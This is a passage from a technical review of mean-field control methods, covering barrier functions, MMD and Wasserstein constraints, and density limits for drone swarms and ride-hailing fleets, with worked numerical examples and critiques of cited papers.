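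The simulators also leave out much of what makes a fleet hard to control. In the 2024 paper, every ride takes 15 minutes and repositioning is instantaneous. In the follow-up, every trip ends within one 20-minute step, as nearly 90 per cent of the recorded rides did, but the longest trips carry vehicles farthest from where the planner wants them. Every driver obeys every instruction, and no rival platform competes for riders. Jusup and colleagues expect driver disobedience to become less of a problem as autonomous fleets spread. Until then, a planner would need data on how often drivers refuse to go to quiet districts, because the constraint depends on those trips.

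## Enforcing population constraints when the dynamics are known

A planner who knows how agents move needs no learned model and no safety margin for model error. Control theorists have studied this easier case both by correcting the agents' velocities from moment to moment and by planning a whole episode under a constraint on the distribution. The work is mostly proofs, with small simulations, and none of the simulations described below constrains W1.

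### Correcting planned velocities

A control barrier function is a safety measure that a controller keeps from falling below zero by limiting how fast it may fall. (It is unrelated to the log barrier, which is a term in the reward.) Wu Fung and Nurbekyan (2024), in *Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions*, extended the idea from single machines to populations. Let h be the slack of a population constraint, so that the population is safe when h ≥ 0. The controller requires

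dh/dt ≥ −k × h

where k is a positive constant. (The paper allows any increasing function that is zero at zero.) When the slack is large, it may shrink quickly, and when it reaches zero, it may not shrink at all. If h ever became negative, the right side would be positive, so h would have to be rising at the very moment it fell below zero. A population that starts safe therefore stays safe.

Agents usually have a planned velocity, for example from a route planner. At each moment, the controller looks for the velocities closest to the planned ones among those that satisfy the condition, so it leaves a safe plan unchanged. If velocities depend linearly on the controls, this search is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves quickly.

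Modelling the population as a distribution also reduces the number of constraints. Keeping every pair among n agents apart takes about n² inequalities, or 40,000 for 200 agents, whereas a population constraint is a single inequality. But that inequality limits only an average, so it cannot guarantee that no two agents collide.

### The condition for an average risk score

Suppose each position s has a risk score w(s), and the average score over the population must not exceed a cap. If agents at s move with velocity v(s), the average score rises at the rate

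∫ ∇w(s) · v(s) μ(ds)

where ∇w is the slope of the score. The condition says that this rate may be at most k times the remaining slack. When the planned velocity v0 breaks it, the smallest correction is

v = v0 − c × ∇w, with c = (planned rise − allowed rise) / ∫ |∇w|² dμ

Suppose agents move on a line with a hazard at position 1, and let the score be w(s) = s², the cap 0.25 and k = 1. Half of the agents are at 0.2 and half at 0.6, so the average score is 0.2 and the slack is 0.05. All of the agents plan to move towards the hazard at speed 0.1, which would raise the average at a rate of 0.08. The allowed rate is 0.05, and the formula gives c = 0.0375. The agents at 0.2 slow down to 0.085 and those at 0.6 to 0.055. The agents nearer the hazard slow down more because their scores rise faster.

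The guarantee holds in continuous time, but if the agents keep these velocities for a full unit of time, the average score reaches 0.255 and exceeds the cap, because the slope of s² increases as they move. In their experiments, Wu Fung and Nurbekyan tuned the time step and the function they use as k by hand, and one of their tasks needed a much smaller time step than the other.

The correction also fails if the denominator is zero. This happens when every agent is in a region where the score is flat, either inside the hazard or far away from it, because no agent can then change the average by moving slightly. This is harmless as long as nothing else raises the risk, but if the hazard moves or the agents are subject to noise, the controller may have no safe velocity to choose.

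### Avoiding and following with 200 agents

Wu Fung and Nurbekyan simulated swarms of up to 200 agents in three dimensions. In one task, a stationary swarm had to avoid an approaching object. In the other, the swarm had to stay close to a moving object. The plan was to do nothing, so the correction produced all the steering. The constraint held throughout both simulations.

They measured distance with the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and mentioned W1 only in a footnote, as a possible alternative. MMD uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two states are. MMD² is the average similarity within the swarm, plus the average similarity within the reference, minus twice the average similarity between the two. MMD² has a simple derivative and can be computed without a transport plan.

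The next table, which is not from the paper, compares the two measures for a swarm at one point and a reference at another, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

| Distance apart | Half of MMD² | Its slope | W1 | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.00 | about 0 | 10 | 1 |

MMD is nearly the same for a swarm 3 units away as for one 10 units away, so the threshold has to be chosen to suit the kernel's width. MMD also shares the main weakness of a W1 separation constraint. If half of the swarm sits on the object and the other half gathers far away, MMD²/2 is 0.25, which still satisfies a required minimum of 0.2.

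### Agents steered by acceleration

A drone cannot change its velocity instantly. It controls its acceleration, and the first derivative of a constraint on positions contains only velocities, so the condition above gives the controller nothing to adjust. Nurbekyan and Wu Fung (2026), in *Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions*, solve this by applying the condition twice. They define a second slack,

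h1 = dh/dt + λ1 × h

and require dh1/dt ≥ −λ2 × h1. Written out, this is

d²h/dt² + (λ1 + λ2) × dh/dt + λ1 λ2 × h ≥ 0

Acceleration appears in the first term. With λ1 = λ2 = 2, a swarm whose slack is 0.5 and shrinking at a rate of 0.8 must brake so that d²h/dt² is at least 4 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The proof also requires h1 to be at least zero at the start. If the slack were shrinking at a rate of 1.2, h1 would be −0.2, and the swarm would already be moving too fast for the guarantee to apply.

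This paper replaces MMD with the average similarity between agents and an obstacle, which must stay below a threshold. A second constraint limits the average similarity among the agents to prevent crowding.

In the avoidance experiment, 100 agents in a plane start around (−3, 0) and head for (3, 0), with a disc of radius 1 in the way. The kernel has width 0.45 and the threshold is 0.001. The swarm crosses the disc and contracts towards the target without correction, but satisfies both constraints at every recorded time when the correction is applied. Nurbekyan and Wu Fung tested two versions, one that chooses an acceleration for each agent and one that interpolates accelerations from a grid of 10,000 combinations of position and velocity.

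The paper reports a minimum distance of 10⁻⁶ from the disc's edge in both versions, but this figure cannot be a distance. A single agent that close to the edge would have an average similarity of about 0.165 to the disc, which would add 0.00165 to the average over 100 agents and exceed the threshold on its own. The figure is probably the smallest slack in the constraints, since the paper also adds an offset of 10⁻⁶ to them to absorb numerical errors.

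The constraint guarantees that at most 0.001/0.165 = 0.6 per cent of the population is inside the disc, because every point there has a similarity of at least 0.165. With 100 agents, none can be inside, while up to six could be with 1,000 agents and the same threshold. This guarantee is much better than that of either MMD or W1 separation because the constraint directly limits closeness to the obstacle.

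In the tracking experiment, the agents have to follow a small disc along a figure eight, with an average similarity of at least 0.78. An uncorrected swarm stays where it is, and both corrected swarms follow the disc. However, the constraint is again an average, so by a rough calculation the swarm could satisfy both constraints even if about 15 of its 100 agents were left behind.

### Limits at every point of the map

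One number per population is not enough for a rule such as "no street may be too crowded". Gao, Pascual and colleagues (2026), in *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control*, let the slack be a whole function of position. (A Banach space is a type of space whose elements can be functions.) For a density limit ρ_max, the slack at x is ρ_max(x) − ρ(x), where ρ is the population's density, and the condition becomes

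rate at which ρ(x) rises ≤ k × (ρ_max(x) − ρ(x)) for every x

With k = 10, the density at a location may increase at a rate of at most 0.5 if it is currently 0.15 and the limit is 0.2. The controller again changes the planned velocities as little as possible, but now subject to one inequality per grid cell.

A density limit can exclude fine oscillations that a W1 constraint allows. For example, the density 1 + sin(2πnx) peaks at 2 for every n, so a limit of 1.5 excludes it. But a density limit allows the whole fleet to gather at the wrong end of the city if it is spread thinly enough there.

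Gao and colleagues also use density limits to bound the probability that two agents are close together. If the density never exceeds ρ_max, two agents drawn at random are within distance d of each other with probability at most ρ_max times the area of a disc of radius d. They call this conflict avoidance, but in a large swarm the probability has to be tiny to keep agents apart. With 10,000 agents and a probability of 1 per cent, each agent has on average about 100 others within distance d.

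On a line, spacing and density are linked more directly. Cesaroni and Cirant (2020), in *1-dimensional multi-agent optimal control with aggregation and distance constraints*, prove that a problem with minimum distances between agents becomes one with an upper bound on density as the number of agents grows. For example, 1,000 agents that stay at least 0.0005 apart have a density of at most 1/(1,000 × 0.0005) = 2.

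The first simulation by Gao and colleagues moves a bell-shaped population centred at 0 to a uniform one between 10 and 14. The density between 3 and 7 is limited to 0.2, so at most 80 per cent of the population fits into that strip at once. The correction slows the population and spreads it out before the strip, and the population still reaches its target. In a second simulation, a population crosses a plane from (1, 1) to (7, 7) and flows around a square obstacle, and a constraint caps the share of agents inside the obstacle.

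In a third simulation, agents compute their own corrections from the positions of nearby agents, with densities limited to between 0.01 and 0.045. They spread out as intended but do not match the target where its density is above 0.045. The paper's convergence theorem does not cover this case because it requires the target itself to be safe. The theorem also assumes that a safe correction exists at every moment.

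Point-like agents have no density, so each agent estimates one by smoothing over a radius r. Gao and colleagues prove that the result approaches the infinite-population solution as the number of agents grows and r shrinks, but they give no convergence rate. In practice, r has to stay large enough for each neighbourhood to contain many agents.

The last simulation puts a lower bound of 3 on entropy, and the paper reports that the swarm reached the safe region and stayed there. The paper prints the slack as the threshold minus the entropy, which looks like a sign error. Implementing the formula as printed would impose an upper bound on entropy and force the swarm to bunch together.

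### Whether W1 can be the safety measure

The controller needs the rate at which W1 changes as agents move. The potential φ is the derivative of W1 when small shares of the population move to new positions, which suggests the formula ∫ ∇φ · v dμ for this rate. The formula can fail when a whole group of agents moves together.

In the three-cell example, the population is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), the reference is (0.6, 0.4, 0) and φ(s) = s. If the 40 per cent of vehicles at 0.5 move right, W1 rises by 0.4 per unit of distance, the rate given by φ. If they move left, W1 falls by only 0.2 per unit of distance, rather than the 0.4 given by φ. This is because one optimal transport plan sends 0.3 of the population from 0.5 to 0 and leaves the other 0.1 at 0.5, so moving the whole group left brings 0.3 closer to its destination and takes 0.1 further from its own. W1 therefore has a kink at this population,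 as |x| does at zero.

Replacing points with smooth densities removes some of the kinks in W1, but not all. A kink remains wherever the population already matches the reference and no mass needs to pass through, because movement in either direction raises W1. A closeness constraint is meant to produce this situation.

A controller can still enforce W1 constraints by using bounds on the rate of change. The following argument is not from the papers. For closeness, take any cheapest plan and keep its pairs of starting points and destinations while the agents move. The pairs still form a valid plan, so W1 can rise no faster than

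(average speed away from the destination, for mass that has to travel) + (average speed, for mass already in place)

where both averages count the whole population. Limiting this sum to k × (C − W1) is enough for safety, and the resulting set of velocities is convex. For separation, keep the potential fixed instead. It remains a 1-Lipschitz function, so it gives a lower bound on W1 and therefore on its rate of change. The division of labour is the same as for estimates of the distance, with plans for closeness and potentials for separation.

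Gao and colleagues avoid the kink by using the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, W2², which is the smallest possible average of the squared distances travelled. Squaring smooths the kink at zero, just as x² is smooth where |x| is not. Alfonsi and Jourdain (2018), in *Squared quadratic Wasserstein distance*, prove that W2² is differentiable at a population exactly when only one plan attains this smallest average and that plan sends all the mass at each place to a single destination. Gao and colleagues assume that the population has a density, which ensures that this condition holds.

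Their formula for the derivative also has the wrong sign. It implies that moving agents in the direction that reduces W2² fastest would reduce the slack of a closeness constraint, when this should increase the slack.

W2 is never smaller than W1, so W2 ≤ C guarantees W1 ≤ C. W2 also penalises vehicles far from their reference positions more heavily. If 96 per cent of the fleet matches the reference and 4 per cent is a full map width away, W1 is 0.04 and W2 is 0.2. A W2 constraint is therefore better at keeping agents out of a distant hazard. In the earlier example with a hazard at [0.9, 1] and C = 0.05, it allows about 1.5 per cent of the agents in the hazard, compared with 11.65 per cent under W1. For separation, W2 ≥ C does not guarantee W1 ≥ C. To guarantee it, the planner needs W2² ≥ C × D, where D is the diameter of the map.

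### Planning a whole episode

Correcting velocities at each moment keeps the population safe but may produce a path far from the best one. *Optimal control of the Fokker-Planck equation under state constraints* (Daudin, 2021) studies the best path for a population whose agents choose their velocities and are subject to random noise. The distribution μ must satisfy Ψ(μ) ≤ 0 at every time, where Ψ is smooth and convex, and the starting distribution must satisfy Ψ(μ) < 0.

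His main condition is that on the boundary of the safe set, where Ψ(μ) = 0, some share of the agents must be able to change Ψ by moving. For an average risk score, this means that ∫ |∇w|² dμ, the denominator in the velocity correction above, is not zero.

Under these conditions, Daudin proves that the planner can replace the constraint with an exact penalty proportional to the size of any violation. Once the penalty is steep enough, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one, and the best velocities change smoothly over time. Without the boundary condition, they may jump when the population reaches the constraint.

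This penalty is zero inside the safe set, so the fleet can reach the limit, whereas the log barrier stops it short. But Daudin's theorem does not cover the Shenzhen simulations, because the theorem assumes known dynamics and continuous motion.

The theorem also excludes density limits and, because of its kinks, W1 in general. Daudin's own example comes close to one W1 constraint. It limits the average of

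√(|x − x0|² + δ²) − δ

which is the distance from x to a point x0 with the kink at x0 smoothed out. Without the smoothing, this average is the W1 distance to a reference with all its mass at x0. The smoothed version is at most δ too low, so a limit of C − δ guarantees W1 ≤ C.

Separation constraints are generally not convex, so they need a different theorem. *Regularity and stability for the Gibbs conditioning principle on path space* (2024) does not require convexity and assumes less smoothness, but it treats a slightly different control problem.

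A method that needs no derivative of the constraint could handle W1 directly. The constraints allowed in *A level-set approach to the control of state-constrained McKean-Vlasov equations* (Germain, Pham and Warin, 2021) include a limit on the W2 distance from a benchmark distribution. The method sets a cost threshold z and searches for the policy that minimises the cost above z plus the largest constraint violation at any time. The smallest z for which this minimum is zero is the estimate of the best achievable cost.

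This estimate can be too low. Germain and colleagues prove that it is exact when the dynamics are linear, the costs are convex and the constraint is a convex function of the population's mean position. It is also exact if the search problem has a policy that attains its minimum. A W1 constraint depends on more than the mean, so a planner would have to rely on the second condition.

### Known dynamics compared with learned dynamics

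The safety margin in Safe-M³-UCRL must cover prediction errors that accumulate over a whole episode. A velocity correction uses a new measurement of the population at every moment, so old errors do not accumulate. If each agent's actual velocity differs from the commanded one by at most e, and the risk score has Lipschitz constant K, the average score can rise at most K × e faster than expected. In the example with w(s) = s², K is 2 on the unit interval, so an error of 0.01 lowers the allowed rate of increase from 0.05 to 0.03. A planner could therefore use a learned model with a velocity correction and only modestly tighten this limit, provided that the platform can observe where its agents are.

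The correction does not account for future events, so it does not move vehicles before a rush hour, and it may respond too late to an approaching obstacle if the agents have limited speed. Nurbekyan and Wu Fung do not limit acceleration in their experiments, and they leave to future work the question of whether a safe control always exists. Planning over an episode can account for limits on speed and acceleration from the start.

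The ride-hailing problem also does not fit the velocity-correction model. In the Shenzhen simulations, passengers take vehicles across the city in a single time step, and the population can become unsafe before the controller can act. The barrier methods described here assume that agents move continuously under the controller's command. Nurbekyan and Wu Fung cite a 2026 extension to agents with random motion, which they say its developers applied to coverage and shepherding. But passenger trips are large jumps to distant destinations, and a controller would have to predict them.
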